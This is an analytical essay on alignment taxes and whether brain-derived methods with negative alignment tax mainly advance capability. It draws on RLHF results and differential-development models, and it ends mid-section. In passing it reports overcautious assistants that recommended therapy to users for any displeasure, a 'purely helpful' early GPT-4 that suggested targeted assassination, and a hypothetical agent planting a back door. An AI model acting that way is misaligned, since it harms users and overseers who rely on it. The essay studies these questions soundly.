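# Are brain-derived AI methods that improve both alignment and capability mainly capability advances?

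## Background: alignment taxes, negative taxes and brain-derived methods

Alignment, in the study of artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which a system pursues what its designers and users intend and avoids harming others. Capability is how well the system performs tasks in general, whatever its use. The two can vary separately. A coding agent can write excellent software and plant a hidden back door in it, which makes it capable but badly aligned. A chatbot that pursues its users' goals but gets most of its facts wrong is well aligned but not very capable.

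### The alignment tax

To align a system, developers usually have to do extra work, such as running more tests or paying people to rate answers. They may also postpone a release or end up with a model that refuses work it could have done. Researchers call this burden the alignment tax. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing the term. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* gives the usual definition: the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. That cost can include developer time, computing power and lost performance as well as money. If there is no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. The tax is highest when aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so that the choice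 is between an unaligned system and none. Most researchers expect a tax somewhere in between, which developers can either accept or find methods to lower.

Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the researcher time, computing and paid human feedback that alignment requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learnt to predict text, into one fit for release. Kokotajlo (2020) had earlier made a similar distinction between performance, cost and date in *Three kinds of competitiveness*. For InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions, Leike guessed that the development tax was 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.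 The tuning took about nine months, and he thought that repeating it with the existing code and data would take three. He also proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned baseline. If it must answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%.

The performance tax is the easiest of these to write down. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a subtraction:

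tax = score of the pretrained model − score of the safety-trained model

where both models sit the same general tests. If the pretrained model scores 70 and the safety-trained one 67, the tax is 3. If the safety-trained one scores 72, the tax is −2, and nothing in the arithmetic forbids that.

Recent work still mostly reports positive alignment taxes, but it measures quite different things. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises people who train models to stop reinforcement learning once the capability loss becomes unacceptable, typically at 2 to 5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It adds that if careful prompting restores a lost skill, the safety training has suppressed the skill, not erased it. The method in *Emergent Alignment* (2026) makes fine-tuning take about 3% longer, which is a small development tax. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that aligned models give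 more uniform answers, which weakens techniques that estimate a model's uncertainty by comparing several of its answers to the same question.

### Below zero

In 2024, AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research team, argued that the best case is better than "no tax". Its post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, defines a negative alignment tax as one where an AI system is more capable because of its alignment properties. This is a stronger condition than a negative result in the subtraction above, since a safety-trained model can outscore its pretrained parent only because the same round of training also taught it something unrelated to safety.

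According to the post, such methods are desirable because developers would adopt them out of self-interest. Its best imaginable case is a technique that removes the risk of human extinction and improves capability so much that nobody could compete without it. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, which makes the case for the research-assistant company Elicit, describes a similar idea called an "alignment windfall", an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and also to increase the company's profits within 3 to 12 months. A method could meet the profit condition by attracting customers or staff, without making any model more capable.

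AE Studio also reported a survey of more than one hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that alignment research with some probability of advancing capabilities should not be done, and about 65% disagreed that advancing alignment and advancing capabilities are mutually exclusive goals. These are weak tests of opinion, as a commenter on the post observed. Even a very cautious researcher could reject both statements, because "some probability" includes the tiniest chance and "mutually exclusive" means no overlap at all. AE Studio acknowledges in the post that the robust techniques it hopes for do not yet exist and that safetywashing (presenting a capability gain as safety progress) is a real concern.

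Why look to the brain for them? Humans are the one known case of high general intelligence that often comes together with cooperation. The post supposes that human brains run "core prosocial algorithms", and that an AI system with a working version of them would be easier to trust and also better at any task that involves other people. A brain-derived method, in the sense used from here on, is an AI technique that engineers take from a finding or theory about how brains work, or train on brain data. AE Studio's favoured candidates are:

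- attention schema theory, which holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention;
- theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want;
- empathy;
- self-other overlap, a similarity between a system's internal representations of itself and of others.

According to the post, these all bear on the same problem of how to design an agent whose own goals include the interests of the agents around it.

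The human example supports less than it may seem to. The post says we can expect such a system not to want to kill everyone to the same degree that we expect this of other people. But people live among others of roughly equal strength, and the post offers only hope about an agent far stronger than everyone near it. It is also somewhat unclear what one would copy. A commenter argued that humans learn most of their social values from experience, through simple and general learning rules, in which case good training data would matter more than any particular brain circuit. The brain also has more than one mechanism. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, distinguishes the parts that learn within a lifetime from the mostly innate parts that supply drives.

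### Three quantities under one name

Another commenter on the AE Studio post pointed out that "alignment tax" can mean at least three things, two of which concern transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society).

- The nearest gap is the difference in difficulty between the safe transformative AI closest to existing technology and the dangerous one closest to it.
- The likely gap is the expected difficulty of the transformative AI that people are likely to build, given that it is safe, minus the expected difficulty of the one they are likely to build whether it is safe or dangerous.
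- The usefulness cost is the average amount by which effort spent on alignment detracts from the capability or usefulness of AI.

The commenter objected that the usefulness cost can be negative while both gaps remain positive, and that it is far too hasty to call that situation optimistic.

For example, suppose the nearest dangerous AI would take 100 units of research effort to build and the nearest safe one 130, so the nearest gap is 30. Developers seldom find the easiest design, so suppose the systems they are likely to build take 10 units more, or 110 for a dangerous one and 140 for a safe one. If there is a 20% chance that they build the safe kind, the expected difficulty of what they build is 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 110 = 116. The likely gap is the difference between the 140 units a safe system takes and this 116, which is 24.

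Now someone invents a brain-derived method, the only alignment work of that year. It raises the usefulness score of current assistants from 60 to 66, so the alignment tax on usefulness is −6. Its effect on the two gaps depends on where else the underlying insight applies.

| Case | Nearest dangerous AI | Nearest safe AI | Nearest gap | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the method | 100 | 130 | 30 | 24 |
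| It shortens both routes equally | 90 | 120 | 30 | 24 |
| It shortens the safe route more | 90 | 105 | 15 | 12 |
| It makes the safe route the shorter one | 90 | 85 | −5 | −4 |

The usefulness cost is −6 in all three cases with the method, so measurements on current assistants could not distinguish them. But if the method shortens both routes equally, the safe route gains no ground on the dangerous one, and dangerous AI is 10 units closer. The method achieves what "negative alignment tax" suggests to most readers only if the safe route becomes the shorter one.

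AE Studio accepted the distinction, replying that capability gains from alignment research do not by themselves make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. It wanted techniques attractive enough that developers seeking capability would switch to the safer approach. In the example, if p is the chance that developers build the safe kind, the likely gap equals (1 − p) times the difference in difficulty between the likely safe design and the likely dangerous one. Raising p from 20% to 50% reduces the likely gap from 24 to 15, although neither design becomes any easier to build. The reply is coherent, but it depends on a claim about what developers will choose, and a usefulness score gives no direct evidence for that claim.

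### A test case: reinforcement learning from human feedback

AE Studio's main example of a negative tax is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that turned raw text predictors into assistants. It is not a brain-derived method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version behind InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative answers produced by the models, and a second network, the reward model, was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its answers to another 31,000 prompts scored higher with the reward model.

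The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On that measure, the alignment tax was strongly negative. But the tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on some public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, which the team called an alignment tax. Mixing text like GPT-3's original training data into the last step of tuning removed most of this decline.

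In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that RLHF imposed severe alignment taxes on their small models but not on their larger ones. After RLHF, their models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples and as well as before on tests with a few examples, which the team called an "alignment bonus". RLHF also modestly improved the larger models' programming, though a coding model without RLHF did slightly better still when given a suitable prompt.

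AE Studio treats the commercial adoption of RLHF as decisive, since every major laboratory uses it, including some that seem to care little about alignment. The post also cites OpenAI's o1 models as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and performance. This example is weaker because, as a commenter noted, OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that it trained o1 this way.

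Critics of the RLHF example say that "useful" and "aligned" measure nearly the same thing, since a model that ignores every instruction is neither. Definitions in the field support this. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defines "aligned with human values" as helpful, honest and harmless, which includes usefulness. Ouyang's team aimed at following the user's intention and used the contractors' preferences as its main measure of success. When one rating measures both alignment and usefulness, the two will rise together whatever the technique does. The improvement may still be real, but the correlation is no evidence about the avoidance of serious harm, the part of alignment that people worry about most.

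The other main criticism concerns what raters are asked to reward. One commenter doubted very much that capability would suffer if raters were told to reward helpful answers and ignore harm, and thought it would probably improve. Bai and colleagues collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and their results are evidence in his favour. Preference models (their name for reward models) trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Assistants trained purely for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful output. In an earlier round, training had pushed harmlessness too far, and the assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* counts RLHF as a windfall, but it also recounts the experience of Nathan Labenz, who volunteered to test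 a "purely helpful" early version of GPT-4. He found it "totally amoral", and it once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow down AI progress.

The sign of the tax therefore depends on the baseline. In another invented example, a pretrained model scores 50, the same model scores 72 after training for helpfulness alone, and it scores 70 after training for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The tax is −20 relative to the pretrained model and +2 relative to the helpful-only model. AE Studio used the first kind of baseline when it compared GPT-4 with its untuned base version. A laboratory that cares only about capability would use the second, because it could train for helpfulness alone. Another commenter made the same point about money: if a company knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability, the alignment method still carries a positive tax.

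AE Studio answered by distinguishing techniques that can serve either alignment or capability, depending on how engineers set them up, from techniques that inherently improve both. It placed a commenter's proposal in the first group. Under that proposal, an AI agent would think through the consequences of an action before taking it. An engineer can have the agent check for effectiveness, ethics or both, and the ethical check adds a little time. AE Studio placed RLHF in the second group, but the purely helpful GPT-4 is evidence against that. Much the same procedure, with different instructions to the raters, produces a capable and amoral system, so in this respect engineers can get RLHF's capability gain without its alignment gain. Still, the narrower virtue of doing what the user asks does seem hard to separate from the capability gain.

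One commenter went further and called RLHF a huge positive tax. He argued that it removes the failures people can recognise and so hides the ones they can't, which makes researchers lose sight of the problem they are meant to solve. The authors thought this was empirically false for current models, which would readily explain how to make anthrax without such training. The commenter was concerned with undetected flaws in future systems and the authors with misuse of present ones, and benchmark scores can't settle either concern.

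### Moving along the curve and shifting it

The AE Studio post proposes that certain techniques "can shift the entire tradeoff curve", a more careful claim than "alignment is free". On a chart of capability against alignment, this curve marks the best combinations available for a given budget and state of knowledge. A developer who makes an assistant refuse more requests moves along the curve, giving up some capability for some alignment. A better technique moves the curve outward, making combinations available that were previously out of reach.

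Anthropic's data show both movement along the tradeoff curve between helpfulness and harmlessness and an outward shift of that curve. Bai and colleagues varied the weight given to harmlessness when training their preference models. A tenfold increase in that weight cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Changing the weight moved a model along its curve, while increasing the model's size shifted the curve outward. Increasing size is about as pure a capability advance as the field has, so an outward shift alone cannot show that a method is mainly a safety advance.

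The shift also does not determine which point a developer will pick afterwards. Suppose a system scores 60 for capability and 60 for alignment, and a new method makes 70 for both possible. The same new curve may also include 85 for capability and 60 for alignment, so a developer under competitive pressure can take the whole improvement as capability and leave alignment unchanged. The post accepts that such choices will persist even with a negative tax.

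A further objection in the comments was that an agent with one goal must do worse at that goal if it also has to serve another. This is true of ideal agents, because adding a constraint can never raise the best achievable result. The reply was that the interests of others should be among the agent's own goals from the start, and that many social skills may depend on this. That is plausible for the systems engineers know how to build, which are far from ideal. A negative tax is therefore always relative to the current state of the art, and it could vanish once someone finds a way to build the same skills without the concern for others.

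### What "mainly a capability advance" can mean

Calling a brain-derived method "mainly a capability advance" can mean that it improves capability more than alignment, or that its net effect is to make a catastrophe more likely. The first claim is hard to assess because benchmark points and progress on alignment have no common unit. Even when people agree on a rough comparison, it does not settle whether the method increases the risk of catastrophe.

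*A note about differential technological development* describes a case in which research appears to help alignment more than capability but does net harm. Its toy model divides alignment into 900 researcher-years of work that many people can do in parallel and about 25 years of work that must happen in sequence. If artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) is 26 years away, there is a year to spare. A line of research that completes all the parallel work but brings such AI forward by two years leaves only 24 years for the sequential work, which is too little time to finish it.

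A method might also make products much more useful while hastening dangerous AI only slightly and removing an obstacle to alignment research. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 in roughly these terms. His "wild guess" was that it had shortened the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days, and he argued that more ambitious alignment methods needed the same technical ingredients. A critic in the comments replied that ChatGPT, whose success he attributed mostly to RLHF, had advanced capabilities as much as some $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano thought that figure far too high, because people were bound to notice how good language models had become, at the latest when GPT-4 came out.

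## How to judge whether a method helps safety more than it speeds up AI

Christiano and his critic disagreed about how much time had been lost because of RLHF. Whether such a loss is justified is a question of differential development, the principle that people should advance risk-reducing technology ahead of risk-increasing technology. The principle predates the debate about alignment taxes, and its early applications to AI look odd today.

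### Differential development since 2002

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the principle in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. For some technologies, such as nanobots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thought people can partly influence how fast technologies develop and in what order, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

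Bostrom called developments "neutral" from a security perspective if they help offence and defence equally, unless responsible countries make them. He also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies most worth promoting. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that in the meantime it could help with other threats, particularly nanotechnology. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people today would put work on superintelligence on that list. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI, and he wonders how far such fashions decide what counts as risk-reducing. He also disputes Bostrom's argument, because a superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped nanotechnological weapons more than the defences against them.

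Later versions put more weight on timing. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes the aim as using the interactions between technologies to reduce risk, by changing when each arrives relative to the others. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) renames the strategy and uses low-emission energy as its model. Sandberg distinguishes safety technologies, which modify the risky technology (carbon capture on a power station), from defensive technologies, which protect people from it without changing it, and from substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk.

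AE Studio hopes developers will replace current designs with a safer one because it works better. Sandberg's encouraging example of such a substitute is solar power, where the price of a module falls by about 20% with every doubling of the cumulative volume shipped. But cheaper solar panels don't improve coal plants, whereas a brain-derived learning method might well improve the systems it was supposed to replace.

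In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika turned the principle into advice for ordinary AI researchers. They call capability spillover "capabilities externalities". They consider a method a clear safety gain if it raises a model's score on a safety measure without changing its general capability. If both rise, the effect on overall safety is uncertain, because a more intelligent system can avoid mistakes more easily but can also do more damage.

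Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, the ability of an image classifier to notice that an input is unlike anything it was built to handle. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at this, so a researcher can raise the safety score by building a more accurate classifier. Hendrycks and Mazeika give no safety credit for that, since ordinary progress would have brought the same improvement. They give credit to methods that detect anomalies better than the classifier's accuracy would predict. They therefore recommend that researchers measure both the safety goal and some correlate of general capability, and show that the balance between them has improved. They recommend that more cautious researchers avoid improving general capability at all. Most of the methods that AE Studio has in mind would pass one of these rules and fail the other.

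Nielsen wonders whether "defensive technology" is well enough defined to be a useful category, though he has not given up on the idea. Well-informed people have told him that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, because they may help humans keep up with AI, and others have told him that they are obviously offensive. Companies or governments could use them to influence or even dominate the people who wear them. Similarly, many analysts claimed that Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile shield would make an American first strike more likely, even though a shield sounds defensive. Nielsen recommends that independent evaluators with different outlooks regularly reassess judgements about which technologies are defensive.

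### The safety margin

Dates are more useful than labels like "offensive" and "defensive" for judging a method that both helps safety and speeds up AI. The safety margin is the date dangerous AI arrives minus the date researchers finish the safety work it requires. If the margin is positive, the work is ready in time.

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose a new method shortens the required safety work by s months if people use it for safety, which has probability a. It brings dangerous AI forward by c months in any case. Then

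expected change in the safety margin = a·s − c

and the method breaks even when a = c/s. Take s = 6 and c = 2. If there is an even chance that people use the method for safety, the expected change is 0.5 × 6 − 2 = +1 month. If the chance is only 20%, the change is 0.2 × 6 − 2 = −0.8 months. Break-even is at one third.

In this model, the harm from speeding up AI is certain, while the safety benefit depends on what people do. A method can therefore do more harm than good even if it helps safety more than capability. In the example, s is three times c, and the method still does net harm at a = 0.2. Rearranging the formula shows that s/c must exceed 1/a for the method to do net good. That threshold is 2 when a = 0.5 and 5 when a = 0.2.

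The variable *a* should stand for the chance that whoever would otherwise build the dangerous system uses the method for safety. Adoption by one conscientious laboratory is not enough because, as Nielsen points out, making one AI system respect human values does not change the systems that one's enemies build. If the method is separable, meaning that developers can take its capability gain without its alignment gain, *a* may be low even if everybody adopts it.

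### If others would have found it anyway

A discovery changes only what happens before someone else would have made it. To see how this affects the model, suppose that dangerous AI is 22 months away and that the safety work also needs 22 months, so the margin is zero. The method makes AI research 10% faster, so dangerous AI arrives in 22/1.1 = 20 months. It makes safety work 37.5% faster, so that work takes 22/1.375 = 16 months. As before, c is 2 and s is 6.

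Now suppose that another team would have found the method 11 months later. Without the first discovery, AI research would have done half its work in 11 months at the old speed and the other half in 10 months at the new speed. Dangerous AI would have arrived after 21 months, so the first discovery brings it forward by one month, not two. The safety work would have taken 11 + 8 = 19 months instead of 16, so s is now 3.

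Both numbers have halved, so break-even is still one third. The expected change is +0.5 months at a = 0.5 and −0.4 months at a = 0.2. Rediscovery therefore reduces the size of a method's harm or benefit, but in this case it doesn't change whether the method is harmful or useful.

People who argue that others would soon have developed a method anyway tend to apply the argument only to the harm of speeding up AI. In the discussion of Christiano's post on RLHF, one participant was "pretty skeptical that no one else would do RLHF". He thought the team behind ChatGPT would have arrived at it, or something equally good, because of its leader's interest in reinforcement learning. If he is right, RLHF sped up dangerous AI very little, but its inventors deserve equally little credit for making models safer. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* treats the general argument,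 that capability work matters little if others would soon do the same, as dangerous, with downsides much larger than they appear.

The verdict can change if rediscovery affects s and c unequally. If AI companies would have found the capability use within five and a half months, but nobody else would ever have adapted the method to safety, c falls to 0.5, s stays at 6, and break-even falls to one in twelve. If instead another safety group was 11 months behind and no company was looking, s is 3, c is 2, and break-even rises to two thirds.

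It is hard to say in general which of these fits a brain-derived method. Sandberg notes that several people come up with some inventions at once because the time is right, while others, called "sleeping beauties", are neglected for a long time. Nate Soares, an alignment researcher, has argued that unusual research is less likely to shorten the time to powerful AI but shortens it more when it does, since nobody else is about to have the same idea. A method from an obscure area of neuroscience could easily be of this kind, in which case its discoverers can't discount c very much.

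### Time lost to every other project

The model so far includes only one body of safety work. In reality many projects run in parallel, and a method that hastens dangerous AI takes c months from all of them, including those it doesn't help. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* makes a related distinction between reasons to delay a technology. One is to build its safeguards first. Another is to have more time, because many kinds of work to reduce risk are already under way and more of it will be finished before a later deadline.

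If three projects must all be ready before dangerous AI arrives, the smallest margin decides the outcome. The table gives margins in months, again with s = 6 and c = 2, assuming people do use the method for safety.

| Project | Before the method | Method speeds up A | Method speeds up C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +1 | −5 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +5 | +3 | +9 |
| Smallest margin | −3 | −1 | −5 |

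Speeding up A improves A's margin by 4 months but the overall position by only 2, because B is now late. Speeding up C, which was already going to be on time, makes the overall position 2 months worse. So s should measure only how much sooner everything required is finished because of the method. By the same reasoning, a method that speeds up dangerous AI and one safety project equally isn't neutral in Bostrom's sense unless that project is the only thing still missing.

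Some of the other projects aren't AI research. Commenters on *A note about differential technological development*, the 2022 post in which Soares set out his view, mentioned recruiting talented students, which takes years to produce results. One commenter hoped for highly enhanced adult humans in about 30 years and observed that some processes can't be sped up by adding more people.

### Work that cannot be hurried

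The pregnancy example is about work that must be done in sequence, which is central to Soares's argument. In his toy model, the serial part of the safety work consists of four strands, each of which takes 25 years however many people work on it.

Research that completes all the divisible work therefore has an s of zero. With the two-year acceleration in his example, the safety margin falls from +12 months to −12, even if a = 1 and everybody uses the results for safety. So the amount of work a method saves is a poor guide to s.

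Soares thinks that observing how present systems behave is mostly parallel work, since many people can do it at once. He thinks that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is more serial, and may even need a new generation of researchers who grew up with the previous generation's half-finished concepts. On this view, testing a known brain-derived technique on fifty more models would add little to s. Working out how human brains come to care about other people might add a great deal, if safe AI requires that understanding.

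Soares's historical examples came from mathematics and theoretical science, and one commenter objected that engineering is much easier to divide, citing the speed of technological progress in wartime. Someone replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle. Another commenter imagined a "craft" of alignment that is good enough for current systems and uses them to help align the next ones. If such a craft can stay ahead of capability, alignment may never need a complete theory, and the 25-year strands are the wrong way to picture the research.

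Serial alignment work may also depend on capable models. A commenter noted that the features inside a small network that recognises handwritten digits are hard to interpret, while those in a much larger image classifier mostly make sense. Researchers who wanted to learn how to interpret networks had to wait for better ones. It is still unclear how much capability researchers need at each stage, and whether they have to produce it themselves.

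Building dangerous AI may also involve serial stages. If so, a method that speeds up only the divisible part of capability research has a small c, just as one that helps only with divisible safety work has a small s. One commenter asked whether Soares had a similar model for capability research, and guessed that he saw few serial steps left there. This matters because if capability mostly needs more computing power and engineering while alignment needs decades of thought, speeding up AI is almost always a bad trade.

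AI may change how much of the work has to be done serially. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and combine the work. Its example is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project and so use more computing at once. Better tools of this kind could make it possible to divide some of the work Soares considers serial, but they would presumably do the same for capability research, so it isn't clear that the margin would grow.

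### Averages and chances

People care about whether the safety work is ready in time, and an average can mislead them about that. In the original example with a = 0.5, the expected change in the margin is +1 month, but the margin actually grows by 4 months if people use the method for safety and shrinks by 2 if they don't.

Suppose we know the margin is +1 month, so the safety work will be ready just in time. The method changes the margin to +5 or −1 months, with equal probability. This raises the average margin to +2 months but lowers the chance of being ready in time from 100% to 50%. The opposite can happen too. If the margin is −3 months and a = 0.2, the method has a 20% chance of changing it to +1 and otherwise changes it to −5. This lowers the average margin to −3.8 months but raises the chance of being ready in time from 0% to 20%.

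Nobody knows the margin this precisely, of course. A more realistic version treats it as a bell curve around an average of m months with a standard deviation of 12, so that the true margin has roughly a two-thirds chance of lying within a year of the average. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Without the method, the chance of being in time is Φ(m/12). With it, the chance is

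a·Φ((m + 4)/12) + (1 − a)·Φ((m − 2)/12)

and setting the two equal gives the value of a at which the method breaks even.

| Average margin before the method | Chance of being in time | Break-even a |
|---|---|---|
| −24 months | 2.3% | 23% |
| 0 | 50% | 34% |
| +24 months | 97.7% | 45% |

When the outcome is very uncertain, the simple formula's answer of one third is almost exactly right. Someone who expects safety work to be very late should accept worse odds, as a losing team does when it takes risks near the end of a match, while someone who expects it to be early should require better odds.

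Soares is pessimistic about alignment but much stricter about capability spillover than most optimists, because he thinks the research in question mostly saves divisible work, so its s is close to zero. If s is zero, the research brings a certain loss of c months, and pessimism about alignment is no reason to accept that loss.

### Which numbers anyone can estimate

The easiest quantity in the model to study is c. Researchers can measure how much a method improves general benchmarks, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, and compare this with the usual rate of progress. If a general index normally rises 12 points a year and the method adds 2, the method is worth about two months of progress. This conversion assumes that the gain carries over to larger models and adds to the gains from developers' other work, and either assumption may be wrong.

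A method can also hasten dangerous AI by attracting money. In the discussion of Christiano's post, one participant guessed that a 2 to 5% increase in total AI investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one to two weeks. He thought the same percentage increase in a single year would make less than a week's difference. He listed factors that affect the answer, including how fast investment was already growing and how quickly its returns diminish, but he didn't derive the figure. His estimate is useful mainly for judging scale, and it suggests that a c of two months would be large for a single technique.

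It is harder to estimate how soon others would have found a method, though researchers can at least look for teams working on similar ideas. They have much less evidence for estimating s, which would require knowing what safety work remains, which parts depend on which, and where the method helps. Soares's toy model does not use measured figures.

The probability *a* depends on what companies and governments decide. Nielsen's account of the "safety loop" gives some idea of when they decide well. The Comet was the first commercial jet aircraft, and three crashed in its first year. Other manufacturers quickly learnt to build safer planes because passengers could see the danger and bore it themselves. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace. So *a* should be fairly high for the part of a method that stops an assistant from annoying its customers, and lower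 for the part that prevents a rare catastrophe years later.

Sandberg's chapter suggests that forecasts of a technology's effects are more trustworthy if the danger follows from its defining features, if it improves in small steps, or if it spreads slowly. Even specialists can fail without these advantages. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks differential development works least well for general-purpose technologies, and a learning method copied from the brain would probably be one.

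One commenter on Soares's post questioned whether c deserves so much attention. He wanted numbers, and suspected that effects on the arrival date are often small compared with other effects, such as those on the attitudes of the people who will build advanced AI. One key variable, he thought, was the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence. He valued each doubling of that period at something like 0.5 to 1% of the future, and thought that keeping deployed systems close to the technological frontier could lengthen it. Others asked why research by safety-minded people would lengthen this period, when it might bring the end forward as much as the beginning, or doubted that the understanding would come before strong superintelligence. The first commenter's objection is fair in principle, since the model leaves out attitudes, but his percentages are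 no better founded than s or a.

### No spillover, or the best ratio?

The model can at least show what results the two rules from Hendrycks and Mazeika give when the inputs are known. Here are four invented methods, with times in months.

| Method | s | c | s/c | Expected change at a = 0.5 | Expected change at a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no spillover | 1 | 0 | no limit | +0.5 | +0.2 |
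| Small, slight spillover | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Large, large spillover | 24 | 6 | 4 | +6 | −1.2 |
| The original example | 6 | 2 | 3 | +1 | −0.8 |

The strict rule of no spillover allows only the top row. At a = 0.5, this means rejecting a method that would add six months to the margin in favour of one that adds two weeks. Choosing by the best ratio has the same problem, because it also ranks the small methods above the large one. A ratio shows whether a method passes the threshold of 1/a, but not how much the method would add to the margin. The threshold is also uncertain, because a is among the least certain numbers in the model.

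The strict rule is crude, but it needs very little information. If c is zero, then a·s − c cannot be negative, whatever s and a are, so nobody has to trust a research team's estimate of s for its own method. Suppose a team believes that its method has an s of 6 when the true figure is 3. With a = 0.5 and c = 2, the team expects to add a month to the margin but actually removes half a month. This error can make a harmful method look acceptable under the ratio rule, but it doesn't affect the result under the strict rule.

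This matters more as the field grows. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a research programme that takes minimal capability spillover as one of its three pillars, argues that safety research which advances capability isn't safe to open up to a broad community. A few careful people might judge well when to make an exception, but thousands of researchers with careers to make probably wouldn't.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer the objection that some safety problems can only be studied with more capable systems. They say that plenty of important problems don't need such systems, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field advance capabilities and study the results afterwards. This is persuasive for anomaly detection but less so for scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that many scalable oversight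 methods improve capability if they work well, and that they are central to some alignment agendas. Another asked whether empirical alignment research without any capability gain is possible even in principle. Judging by anomaly detection, it can come close, although no set of benchmarks can prove that a method adds no capability at all.

The strict rule rejects every brain-derived method with a negative alignment tax, because the capability gain is the reason developers are supposed to adopt it. Supporters of these methods have to show that the capability gain raises a by enough to offset c. A method with no spillover and an s of 6 would add only 0.6 months to the expected margin if it had a 10% chance of safety use because no company profits from it. A version with a c of 2 would add 1 month if its commercial appeal raised that chance to 50%, and it would need a chance of about 43% to match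 the unprofitable version.

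## The argument that competing developers will adopt methods that pay for themselves

AE Studio argues that commercial appeal would raise the chance of safety use a great deal, because competition would leave developers little choice. Its 2024 post doesn't set the argument out in steps, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Strong incentives will produce ever more capable AI, whatever safety researchers do.
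2. Developers skip safety measures that cost them performance.
3. If a method improves both alignment and capability, every serious developer will adopt it.
4. Once developers adopt it, they stop building designs that are equally capable but less safe.

AE Studio concludes that, under present conditions, a method that improves both alignment and capability is "probably" better than one that makes AI equally safe but has no effect on capability.

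In 2021 AE Studio began working on brain-computer interfaces, partly in the hope that people with enhanced intelligence could help solve alignment. OpenAI then released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in quick succession, and AE Studio adopted its present position after concluding that the interfaces would probably arrive too late. Its recent job advertisement, *Alignment Research Manager*, describes a 160-person consultancy that funds alignment research from its profits. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the agenda has the equivalent of 15 full-time staff, and summarizes it as an empirical search for negative alignment taxes.

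AE Studio also markets alignment research to the US government. Three defence and intelligence procurement programmes have rated its work "Awardable", though this rating doesn't mean that anyone has bought it. The company therefore has an obvious interest in the claim that alignment pays for itself. That is a reason to check its examples carefully, but it doesn't make any of the argument's premises false.

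### Whether anyone can slow AI down

The 2024 post describes a "trillion dollar attractor state" that pulls the world towards more powerful AI. In *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI*, the company's chief executive, Rosenblatt (2025), agreed with David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that halting or slowing AI development would be "like ordering the tides to stop".

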